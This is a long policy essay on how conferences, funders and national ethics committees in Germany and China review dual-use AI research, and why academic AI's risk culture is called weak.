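Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS normally see a paper only if somebody flags it. They read up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July, according to the conference's call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). They advise the programme committee and suggest changes, while the main review decides whether a paper gets in. The committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the conference's code of ethics, but it rarely does, and in past cases it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The rules also allow the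 conference to investigate after publication, revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' universities.

Since 2026, NeurIPS has also required researchers who submit new datasets to fill in "Responsible AI" fields in the machine-readable file that describes the data (NeurIPS, 2026). The requirement does not cover models, which can be at least as easy to misuse.

Future authors can learn little from how the conference has applied its rules. NeurIPS (2024) said in an earlier call that ethics reviews become public only if the author agrees, while all the main reviews are public. This protects researchers from a public dispute over a mistaken flag, but a student with a hazardous model can't easily look up what reviewers asked of earlier authors with similar models.

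### Security conferences

Security researchers faced these problems earlier because their experiments can harm people directly. The Menlo Report of 2012, which the IEEE security symposium used to judge the kernel study, takes three principles from medical research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

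Suppose researchers want to take over a botnet, a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software. They can't ask the computers' owners for consent before they know who the owners are, and a mistake could crash a computer in a hospital. Under the Menlo principles, the researchers would have to consider both the owners and the hospital's patients, check that the plan was legal and prepare to limit any damage.

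Prunkl and colleagues name several computer networking conferences, including SIGCOMM, that go further than guidelines. They require IRB approval for research on users or their data, and reserve the right to judge the ethics themselves. In 2015 SIGCOMM received a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites they could reach. After a long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The statement could not protect anyone whose browser had already contacted a banned site.

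The IEEE symposium now has a research ethics committee, which looks at papers that reviewers flag and can recommend that the chairs reject them. This should make it harder for reviewers to let a concern drop, as they did with the kernel paper, but it does not help if no reviewer notices a problem.

USENIX Security, another leading conference, relies less on flags because it requires an ethics section in every submission. Authors have to consider who the research and its publication could affect, explain what they did to reduce the harm, and justify going ahead. Reviewers can question this account, ask for changes or recommend rejection.

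An account of past decisions is easier to review than a forecast. Reviewers can ask for evidence that authors told a software company about a flaw in March and waited for the repair, but they cannot check in the same way whether a new training method will harm democracy. For hazardous work, AI conferences could borrow this part of the security model by asking authors what they tested before release and whom they consulted.

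### Review after the work is done

Conferences receive papers after the experiments are finished. Prunkl and colleagues therefore class conference review as late, whereas ethics committees and funders can step in near the start. In the single main-track rejection of 2021, the chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due, so months of work were wasted. If somebody had raised the same points at the planning stage, the authors might have designed the study differently.

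The paper may also be public already. The NeurIPS (2026) template includes a preprint option, and authors can distribute that version as they like as long as they don't name the conference. Rejecting a paper then denies its authors some prestige but leaves the method online. Hecht and colleagues foresaw this in 2018 and asked journalists to question researchers about the harms of work that had not been through peer review. Some of the group wanted journalists not to cover preprints at all.

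Supporters of conference review reply that authors plan for it. A student who knows reviewers will ask about harm may choose a different dataset or project a year before the deadline. Prunkl and colleagues hope that repeated reflection could eventually produce a generation of researchers who steer their work towards public benefit.

Some evidence suggests that the NeurIPS process had an effect outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited it as an impetus for their own ethics reviews. At Stanford it can only have been one of the influences, because the founders of the review trace the idea to an email about a failed grant application.

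Effects on research itself are harder to find. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* used a classifier on more than 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 to measure how much of their text dealt with ethical values or social problems. The share rose and fell with no clear trend, even though NeurIPS and other conferences introduced their requirements during those years. Teams of only computer scientists produced a growing part of this material, from 49% in 2014 to 71% in 2024, and changing norms in the field are one possible reason. But the measure also counts papers that apply AI to healthcare or misinformation, so it is weak evidence of whether researchers avoided dangerous projects.

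Asking researchers to list the risks of their projects earlier, when they apply for grants, would not be enough either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder did this with nanoscience researchers. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who looked beyond minor matters had usually brought in specialists from other fields.

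The reply is most convincing for rules that authors can look up before they begin. NeurIPS lists withdrawn datasets, so a student can avoid them from the start. If a conference requires ethics approval before an experiment, researchers have a reason to seek it in time, which the Minnesota group did not do. A general request to reflect on the research's effects on society gives a student much less to act on when choosing a project, and is easy to leave until the week of the deadline.

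### Disclosure and conditions of use

Some researchers want conferences to do more than advise. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, call for formal vetoes over how others use AI research when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law. Conferences and the repositories that host models could require authors to disclose risks, and could enforce conditions on use. Universities would set up veto committees, and funders would make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards. The communities most exposed to the harm, such as people under surveillance, would have binding authority in these decisions. The vetoes would cover transfer and deployment, while researchers would stay free to investigate and publish. To prevent abuse of the vetoes, the proposal includes thresholds set in advance, collective decisions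 and a right of appeal.

The paper supports its case with a toy model of how responsibility gets lost between institutions. Each of *n* actors holds an equal share of the responsibility, and each handover succeeds with probability α, so the share that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13%. With a veto, the model sets the share to 100%. The advantage of a veto is therefore assumed, and the paper offers no data on how often a real veto would work.

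This job is also hard for conferences in practice. They can refuse or withdraw a paper, but they cannot control copies of the weights, whereas a repository can check who downloads a model and close the account of someone who breaks the rules. Conferences have the most influence over authors just before acceptance, which the authors badly want. NeurIPS already accepts some papers on condition that the authors remove a dataset or restrict access to their code. It could as easily require them to place hazardous weights in a repository that vets its users, provided they had not already released the weights with the preprint.

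## Germany and China: committees whose remit includes AI research

Conferences and funders can only question researchers who submit work or apply for money. Germany and China have asked research institutions to set up their own committees, which consider harm to people outside a study and cover AI as well as biology. Researchers can ignore the German committees' advice, but the Chinese committees' decisions are binding. In China, officials also arrange a second review of the most sensitive projects.

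### What counts as research of concern in Germany

The German system grew out of the H5N1 bird flu dispute. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, published recommendations on "security-relevant research", roughly what other countries call dual-use research. The two bodies also set up a Joint Committee to get the recommendations adopted. Institutions were to create committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by the German abbreviation KEF.

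*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), the Joint Committee's fifth report, defines research as security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse can occur directly and the potential damage is significant.

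The first part covers a very wide range of research. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert give examples from almost every discipline, including linguistics, where work on speech recognition could help a government listen in on its citizens. How much the second part narrows this range depends on what "directly" means. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a 2026 guide for the committees, defines misuse as direct if no significant further steps lie between the result and the harm. Under the guide, committees should consider what skills, equipment and other resources a malicious person would need, and how long the misuse would take.

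This test works fairly well for AI. The drug-discovery company's list of toxic molecules was still some way from being a weapon. A model that can already break into computers is much closer to causing harm, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it.

### How a committee handles a case

The guide includes a model statute, revised in December 2025, that institutions can adapt. Under the statute, researchers should apply to the committee before they start a project that may be security-relevant, or as soon as they notice a risk in a project already under way. The committee can open a case itself if it hears about such a project, but it does not have to follow up anonymous tips.

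Some cases reach the committees through funders. DFG asks applicants to check their projects against the recommendations and, if they see a direct risk, to explain how it compares with the benefits and how they would reduce it. If the university's rules require a committee opinion, applicants should attach it. In calls for international projects on quantum technology and the bioeconomy, the federal research ministry has required applicants with a risky project to consult their committee first, if they have one.

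Suppose a doctoral student at a German university wants to train an open-weight model to break into computers and then publish the weights. The committee's chair would take a first look, normally within two weeks. If the risk seemed insignificant, the committee could clear the project by a unanimous vote. Otherwise it would hold a formal review, which should take no more than four weeks.

The committee would have at least five members from different disciplines. They should include a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology, and they could call in a specialist in machine learning. The guide suggests questions for them to consider:

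- whether comparable information is already public, so that the project would add little to the danger;
- how much damage misuse could do, and whether countermeasures exist;
- what harm could follow if nobody did the research.

The committee might recommend using a different method, delaying publication, releasing the weights only on request, or dropping the project. DFG and Leopoldina consider it inappropriate to set general "red lines", so the committee would judge this project on its own facts. The student would therefore find it harder to predict the committee's advice than a biologist in 1974 who could look up the list of deferred experiments.

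The model statute obliges the student to answer the committee truthfully and give it access to relevant documents, but not to follow its opinion. The committee sends a copy of its decision to the university's leadership, and more publishers and funders now ask for such opinions. A student who ignored a negative opinion might therefore have trouble later, but the procedure would not stop them from uploading the weights the same day.

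### Why the opinions do not bind

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects the freedom of research, which makes it difficult for a public university to forbid a lawful project because a committee objects to its possible consequences. The DFG and the Leopoldina leave the final responsibility with the project's lead researchers. They also argue that laws can only partly control the risks of research, because methods keep changing and people can rarely predict how others will use the results.

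However, constitutional protection does not rule out binding rules. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert write that research freedom has to be weighed against other constitutionally protected goods, and German researchers must already obey laws on genetic engineering, infectious agents and exports. The pathogen rules also apply to companies, whereas the US policy of 2026 works mainly through federal funding. Germany could probably give a committee a veto over a narrow class of very dangerous projects. The veto would need a basis in law and a good reason each time it was used. The Joint Committee has not asked for this power.

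Germany's states run most of its universities, and the higher education laws of eight states call on universities to consider how people might misuse their research. Four of these states, Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein, explicitly require research ethics committees to be involved.

### How many cases the committees see

At the end of 2025, more than 120 committees advised over 300 institutions, according to the DFG and Leopoldina. Fifteen Bavarian universities, for instance, share one committee. About a third of the institutions rely on an existing ethics committee that has taken on this extra task. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that application forms at these committees still focused mainly on the welfare of study participants, so a computer scientist might be asked little about misuse.

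The Joint Committee surveys its contacts at the institutions every two years. In the first four surveys, the contacts reported at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee over those eight years. Nine projects received an entirely negative opinion.

| Cases reported for 2022 and 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| All cases | At least 30 |
| Biology | 7 |
| Engineering | 6 |
| Computer science | 2 |
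| No subject given | 15 |
| Approved without conditions | At least 7 |
| Approved with conditions | 11 |
| Advised against entirely | 2 |

The report does not count AI cases separately. Any could be among the two from computer science, the engineering cases or the 15 with no subject. At least one university has prepared for AI cases. The ethics committee of Hamburg's informatics department asks applicants about misuse and military use, as well as test subjects and data protection.

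Many of the cases described were more about who was involved than what the results could do. This was true of both projects that committees advised against entirely. One was an energy project that the committee considered arms cooperation, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with their country's military. A third committee partly advised against developing simulation software with an American and a Chinese company that had close military ties. In biology, by contrast, committees set conditions on the experiments. One wanted to see risky results again before publication, and another recommended a higher level of containment than the state authority had required.

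Only 72 of 142 contacts answered the survey, and their institutions had 59 of the 122 committees known at the time, so the real number of cases is probably higher. But just 11 committees accounted for all 30 cases. The figures stop at the end of 2023, and DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026) announces a newer report from the Joint Committee.

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert interpret the low numbers as a sign that research of concern remains a rare exception in universities. This is plausible for most disciplines, but it would be more convincing if researchers knew about the committees. On a scale from 0 to 100, the contacts rated their committee's visibility within the institution below 50 on average, and a quarter rated it below 30. Only 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching on the subject at their institution, and 24 reported training for staff.

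The Joint Committee acknowledges the weakness and recommends that all degree programmes teach basic ethics and how to assess risk. It also wants more resources for the committees. Under the model statute, members serve as part of their normal duties without extra pay, and the committee need only meet once a year. A committee that rarely sees a case has little chance to build up experience, and it can lose what its members have learned when they leave.

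### Civil clauses

Some German universities go further than asking for advice and adopt civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes only. Thuringia's higher education law requires universities to adopt one, while North Rhine-Westphalia removed the civil clause from its law in 2019. The wording of these clauses varies a lot. At the Technical University of Darmstadt, researchers can use a checklist to assess whether a project is compatible with the university's clause.

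Civil clauses and ethics committees deal with different dangers. Civil clauses generally do not address misuse by criminals, terrorists or governments that violate human rights, so the student's hacking model could comply with the clause and still help extortionists. A project to protect military hospitals from cyberattacks might also violate a strict clause even though it endangers nobody. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that military use is not automatically misuse, for example when a country defends itself.

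Supporters see the clauses as a way to keep universities out of weapons development. In 2024 the Left party asked the federal government to strengthen the mechanisms that exclude military and dual-use work from academic research. But excluding all dual-use work would be very hard in AI, because the same image-recognition method can find tumours or military targets. In dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Forscher wollen Maßnahmen gegen Wissenschaftsspionage* (2026), Christoph Schmidt, president of the Leibniz Association of research institutes, says that AI and other key technologies almost inevitably have several uses, including military ones.

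Several lawyers have also questioned whether a university can reconcile a civil clause with its staff's research freedom, since professors who want to work on defence have that freedom too. Some universities have responded by sending disputed projects to their ethics committee, which can consider what a project would do. This seems fairer than judging it by who funds it.

### The pressure to drop the clauses

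Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the politics of military research. That year acatech, the national academy of engineering, called for abolishing civil clauses completely so that universities could contribute to defence. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, argued in 2023 and 2024 for relaxing the strict separation of civilian and military research. The research ministry and two parties in parliament agreed. In early 2024 Bavaria's government proposed to ban the clauses at its universities and to oblige them to cooperate with the armed forces when national security required it.

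The pressure has continued. According to a Bundestag paper, the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to fund security and defence research, including cybersecurity, to make it easier for universities to work with the armed forces. In February 2026, EFI's *Forschung und Innovation als Sicherheitsfaktor für Deutschland* called for more institutions and companies to take part in security research. taz's *EFI-Gutachten zu Sicherheitsforschung* predicted that the recommendations would reopen the debate over civil clauses. The same month, *Innovation durch Sicherheit, Innovation für Sicherheit*, a policy paper from Stifterverband, an association that promotes research and education, described security-relevant research as a core part of civilian innovation.

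After controversy over cooperation with China at CISPA, a Helmholtz centre for information security, lawmakers from Germany's governing parties proposed tighter rules in October 2026 for research that could help foreign powers. *Koalition will neue Regeln für Forschungs-Kooperationen mit China* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reports that the Christian Democrats want a law that ties federal money to the protection of sensitive knowledge. They gave research organisations until the end of the year to write binding rules for cooperation outside the EU. The Social Democrats also want binding standards and a list of sensitive technologies.

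The committees were created to consider how research could harm people, for example whether a model could help someone attack a hospital and endanger its patients. Asking whether a foreign partner might take valuable knowledge serves a different aim, protecting the state's interests. Both questions are legitimate, but the second requires knowledge of foreign militaries and governments that, as DFG and Leopoldina point out, not every committee has. The German Science and Humanities Council has taken on the service office of a new National Platform for Research Security (Wissenschaftsrat, 2026), which may supply some of this knowledge. In 2024, the presidents of DFG and the Leopoldina warned against overloading the committees and wanted them to concentrate on how people could misuse specific results and methods.

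### China's measures of 2023

China made ethics review a legal duty for a much wider range of institutions. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), which took effect that December and apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An institution that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The measures do not define these areas precisely, so an institution has some room to decide that it does not need a committee.

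China's measures cover research on people and animals, and also other work that could create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A Chinese committee could therefore review a hazardous model that would escape review in the United States because the research involved no human subjects. When reviewing work with data and algorithms, members consider whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether the researchers have plans for emergencies.

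The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution. The institution registers it on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up and files an annual report. The committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it. Researchers may not go ahead without approval, and those who do, or who obtain approval by deception, can face penalties.

Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. Three of them involve AI:

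- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk.

The institution's own committee reviews a listed project first. The institution then asks the local government or the responsible ministry to convene a panel of at least five experts, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's opinion. Projects can skip this second review if they already need a government licence that takes ethics into account. Once the committee has approved a project, the institution must also register it.

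If a Chinese group wanted to develop a model for changing opinions on a large forum, as in the University of Zurich's persuasion experiment, it would probably need the second review and could not treat its committee's objections as mere advice. It is less clear that the list covers the student's hacking model, which would not shape public opinion and might count as an autonomous decision-making system only if it chose and attacked targets by itself. Otherwise, the university's own committee might be the only one to review it.

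### The AI-specific draft of 2025

In August 2025 China's industry ministry published draft measures on the ethics of AI research and development and invited comments until late September. The draft would apply the general system to AI in more detail. Universities would remain responsible for reviewing their own projects, but one without a suitable committee could send its work to an outside ethics service centre. Reviewers would examine fairness, controllability, transparency and whether someone could be held responsible for what the AI does. The same three kinds of AI work would need a second review.

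The service centres could help a small university that has nobody qualified to assess a model. They could also reduce review to buying a certificate, particularly if centres compete for customers. A consultation draft does not bind universities, and a final version may differ. The duties in the 2023 measures apply to AI research either way.

### The two systems compared

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
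| Who must act | Institutions should set up a committee and researchers should apply to it; some states and funders require this | Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must have a committee, and project leaders must apply to it |
| What triggers review | A possibility that others will misuse the results | Use of human subjects or animals, or wider ethical risks; an official list triggers the second review |
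| Whether the verdict binds | No | Yes |
| Whose interests it protects | Anyone whom misuse could harm, and increasingly national security | Research participants, users and the public, including public order |

Germany's definition works better for dual-use research because it directs reviewers to what other people could do with the results. Chinese reviewers must consider a longer, vaguer list of risks, and could approve a model as fair and transparent without thinking much about how criminals might use it. But a Chinese committee that does see the danger can stop the project, while a German one has to persuade the researchers.

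The strongest objection to the Chinese system is that it may protect the government as much as the public. A rule on algorithms that guide social consciousness can protect people from manipulation, but where the state controls political speech, officials can also use it to discourage research they find inconvenient, such as a study of how censorship affects opinion. Officials also arrange the second review, so the experts are independent of the university but not necessarily of the state.

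Committees may also lack independence from their universities, because a university appoints the committee that reviews its own projects and may be reluctant to lose a prestigious grant. The Chinese measures partly address this by requiring outside members, obliging institutions to protect the committee's independence and keeping its members off the second panel. German committees depend on their universities similarly, although under their model statute members are not bound by instructions, and their opinions cannot directly stop a project.

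A Chinese university can register a committee, file its report every year and still approve every project after a few minutes' discussion. The rules don't show how often this happens, or how often officials punish institutions that skip review. Germany's surveys are incomplete, but they do show that committees handle few cases and that many researchers have not heard of them. A Chinese report on how many AI projects committees reviewed, changed and refused would be much better evidence than a count of registered committees.

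## Why the culture in academic AI is said to be weak

More than 120 German committees can advise on hazardous research, but they report very few computing projects. This would not surprise critics of academic AI, who claim that most researchers in the field rarely ask how other people could misuse a result, and seldom change, delay or withhold it when they do see a danger. Surveys of opinion cannot settle this claim because it is about conduct, and a researcher who worries a great deal about AI may still upload a dangerous model. The claim could be true even if biologists behave no better.

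### The diagnosis of 2022

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body that studies how data and AI affect society, made an early version of the claim in *Looking before we leap* (2022). The institute and its partners held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts.

Research ethics committees were found to be badly equipped for AI. Members often served without pay and had little training in the subject. Their principles came from medicine, where a researcher usually meets the patient, but an AI researcher may never learn whose photographs are in a dataset. Committees normally reviewed a project once, before it began, although many harms only become visible later. Some had approved image-recognition studies that claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality.

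The institute also blamed incentives, because researchers gained little from thinking about how their work affected society. They also had little time to do so, since companies were selling text-to-image services less than a year after the initial research came out. The institute wanted funders and conferences to ask for impact statements, and universities to pay for reviewers' time. According to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, Britain's arts and humanities funder built the recommendations into a new programme on responsible AI.

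The workshops are good evidence of what goes wrong in committees but weaker evidence about the habits of the whole field, because the institute mostly consulted committee members and people who already worked on AI ethics.

Some later critics put less blame on individuals. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), a bioethics commentary on dual-use research, argues that ethical evaluation focuses too narrowly on researchers' intentions. Responsibility can be lost between stages of a project, for example when a system that began as research is deployed in a setting with fragmented oversight. On this view, well-meaning people can produce a weak culture because the ethical question rarely comes up as a single decision that someone has to make.

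### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers do worry about misuse. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey, run in the summer of 2024, of people who had recently posted AI papers online. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, they most often described malicious use (10.6%) and incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), ahead of misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

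Only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. But respondents could name only one worry, so someone who chose misinformation may also think a catastrophe is quite possible. The survey is more than two years old, and only about 5% of the people invited completed it.

Researchers were much more optimistic than the public. While 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, only 57% agreed in a 2023 survey of the British public. Optimists may still recognise the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high benefits and high risks.

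Other answers in the same UCL survey may help explain why worry does not always lead to action. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that can match or beat humans at most tasks, while 24% disagreed. A researcher who expects a capability to arrive anyway has less reason to give up a paper that brings it closer. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey team's first report, adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

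### Recognising misuse and preventing it

Published papers give more direct evidence of conduct. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews research on AI agents that use language models to attack computer systems on their own, much like the hypothetical student's hacking model. Few if any areas of AI have a more obvious potential for misuse.

| What the papers reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
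| The work could have a dual use | 57% |
| Both harms and benefits | 44% |
| Specific countermeasures against misuse | 15% |
| A weighing of harms against benefits and an explicit decision | 7% |

Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure. These papers were much more likely than the others to give generic advice on defence (52% against 9%). They were also more likely to report a concrete countermeasure (23% against 4%), but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Thinking about misuse seems to lead authors to offer generic advice, but it is unclear whether it leads them to do more.

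The real gap could be smaller, because some groups may have warned the owners of vulnerable systems without mentioning it in the paper. The review also notes that 43% of the papers were published without their code. Some authors may have withheld it to protect people, but authors also withhold code because it is untidy or because they want to use it for another paper.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) sampled research on attacking and defending language systems and found that most of the papers did not mention misuse. Some authors claimed their work carried no inherent risk, most often when they were proposing a defence. This is sometimes fair, but a paper on a defence usually has to explain the attack too. The review concludes that the researchers had largely failed to adopt the ethical norms of cybersecurity, even though they worked on security problems.

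Both reviews support the claim about conduct, at least for security research, but they do not explain it. Critics have offered several explanations, some supported by much better evidence than others.

### Careers that reward speed

A student who spends a month testing how criminals could use a model usually produces nothing that a conference will publish. Another group may publish a similar method in the meantime. Supervisors face the same pressure, since their grants and promotions depend on papers.

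*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes this pressure through interviews with researchers who build AI for socially useful purposes. One interviewee compared students who could publish about three papers a year with those who might spend months on the engineering needed to deploy a useful system, with "no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Testing for misuse, though different work, also takes time away from publishing.

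The best-known study of what the field rewards is now mainly of historical interest. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 of the most cited papers presented in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. They chose these papers because other researchers imitate highly cited work. According to Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team annotated over 3,500 sentences for the values they expressed. As a check, two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect).

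*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in the first version of Birhane and colleagues' study, appearing in 87% of the papers. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common. In the version published in 2022, 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. All of these papers came out before NeurIPS first required impact statements in 2020, so the study cannot show how authors write now.

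A newer measure covers far more papers. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, the study of AI papers from 2014 to 2024, also used a language model to extract each paper's main research question. A classifier then labelled 12% of these questions as dealing with ethics or a social problem. This figure cannot be compared with Birhane's 15%, because the samples and definitions differ. A low figure is also partly to be expected in a technical field, where researchers can prove a theorem about optimisation without a social motive and the proof may never hurt anyone.

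Together, these studies show clearly what AI researchers get rewarded for. None compares what researchers do under different incentives, so the size of the incentives' effect on dangerous projects remains unknown.

### The declining share of social scientists

The same study gives some support to the idea that researchers from other fields may notice harms that computer scientists miss. It sorted teams by their members' previous publications. Teams that included people from the social sciences or humanities but nobody from the natural sciences addressed a societal question in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers.

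But these mixed teams' share of the sentences that the classifier judged societal fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024. Teams of only computer scientists have replaced them in this work, and now write on topics from medical images to gender and race.

This can be read as a strength or a weakness. Computer scientists may have accepted that social questions are part of their job, as critics wanted, or they may be answering those questions without the people who know most about them. The UCL report gives some support to the second reading, since its respondents wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science research.

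The study cannot show which of these readings is correct. Its classifier does not measure how well a paper handles its subject. It also labels researchers by their past publications, so a social scientist who has spent ten years publishing in computing may count as a computer scientist.

### Harms that seem remote

Many AI researchers build components that other people combine with their own. One group might find a cheaper way to train models, a company might use it to build a coding assistant, and a criminal might then use the assistant to write an attack. The first group had no control over these later uses, and its members may reasonably feel that the attack was not their fault.

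David Widder and Dawn Nafus studied this way of thinking in 2023 by interviewing engineers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their argument that building AI from modules lets people accept responsibility only for the parts they directly control, and potentially ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports a similar finding from interviews with people who built technologies that embodied ideas of what makes communication human. Twelve participants, a majority, believed that their work would not affect how later researchers or users thought about human communication. Those who specialised in AI judged their systems only by standard metrics such as precision, while those who studied how people interact with computers talked more about bias.

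Sometimes the harm really is remote. A group that speeds up matrix multiplication cannot do much about fraud, and making its members write about it would waste their time. The explanation is a stronger criticism when the research is closer to the harm. A student who trains a model to break into computers can't plausibly say that misuse depends on a long series of choices by other people.

### Committees without the right expertise

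When committee members don't understand an experiment, they tend to ask about the parts they recognise, so researchers come to think that ethics means consent forms and data storage. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites evidence that researchers see research ethics as procedural but find the ethics of effects on society "fuzzy" because there are no agreed standards.

*Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reports interviews with researchers in a European case study. One interviewee recalled the censorship experiment that had used strangers' browsers to contact banned websites, and joked that the review board was satisfied once it knew the researchers were "not showing angry colors to people". The board had considered the usual risks of a psychology experiment but missed the danger to people under repressive governments. The interviewee had never seen a board take a strong stance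 on ethics.

Adding a specialist to a board might help less than critics hope. Another interviewee, who worked in the field, sometimes had trouble judging whether a measurement was ethical and doubted that a board would find it easier.

There is good evidence that ethics committees lack expertise, but it is less clear how much this affects the wider culture. Many AI projects never go to a committee, so better reviewers would not change the habits of the researchers on those projects.

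### Industry money

A professor who depends on a company for computing power may avoid research that would embarrass it, and so may a student who hopes to work there. Both may come to share the company's view of which problems matter, even without any pressure from it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out an unusual difficulty: technology companies fund much of the research on the effects of their products and also control the data it needs.

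*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. It also criticises an AI policy article by 17 authors for not disclosing that five of them were affiliated with for-profit companies.

Relatively few AI papers acknowledge direct industry funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about 51% of papers, five times as many as industry. These figures are a lower bound because authors do not acknowledge all their funding, and the database did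 not include NeurIPS. Still, public funders pay for enough AI research that they could influence its culture more than they do.

Industry-funded papers had an outsized influence, with about 12% reaching a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may choose stronger groups to fund, so the money might not be why their papers are cited more.

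None of this shows that company money makes researchers more careless, and in some cases it could make them more careful. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate laboratories have more resources for ethics review than universities do and have experimented with ways to consider broader effects, although they keep their decisions secret.

It can be hard to tell whether industry has influenced scientists or they sincerely agree with it. Beobachter, a Swiss magazine, obtained an email in which scientists from the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne warned members of parliament that a proposed AI regulation was too strict and endangered the country's competitive advantage. A company might have made the same argument, but so might a scientist who has never taken its money. A better test would be to compare similar research groups with and without industry funding and see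 which of them assess how their work could be misused or withhold dangerous results.

### Openness as a norm

Academic AI has a strong research culture in one respect, since researchers expect each other to share code, data and models. A group that keeps its weights private may seem to be hiding something, and other people can't check its results. A student who wants to release a hacking model would therefore be following a norm, and would have to break it to withhold the model as a precaution.

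The review of papers on attacking agents fits this account, since researchers apparently released the code for more than half of them. Researchers also release datasets. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a collection of 70,000 faces from a photo-sharing website, which its creators released for other researchers to use. The institute notes that making science reproducible conflicts with keeping data away from people who would misuse it, and its participants largely agreed that committees struggle with this conflict.

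Openness also has benefits, which may be increasing. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that companies keep their strongest models secret, so universities cannot examine or reproduce the systems that other scientists rely on. A university that stopped publishing its own models would make this problem worse. The sensible criticism of the openness norm is only that it has no widely accepted exception for the few results that are dangerous to release. This plausibly leads to more risky releases, but nobody seems to have compared fields with different norms.

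### No licence to lose

Computer scientists generally need no licence and can keep working after a professional society expels them, whereas a doctor who seriously harms patients can lose the right to practise. Some people therefore think AI researchers would be more careful if they belonged to a licensed profession.

The lack of licensing is a doubtful explanation, because university biologists and chemists generally don't need a personal licence to do research either, although they may need permits for particular materials. The biologists who halted recombinant DNA work in 1974 had no licence to lose. Licensing may still help in medicine, but it doesn't explain a difference between AI and biology, and no study has tested whether it would change AI research.

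### The case for the defence

People who call the culture in academic AI weak often compare it with biology, but biologists do not set a very high standard. After decades of committees and codes, most junior life scientists in the 2022 survey still fell short of their own standard for considering risks. Biology has better review systems than AI, but there is little evidence that its researchers have better habits. That is a good argument against AI simply copying biology, though it does not show that either field behaves well enough.

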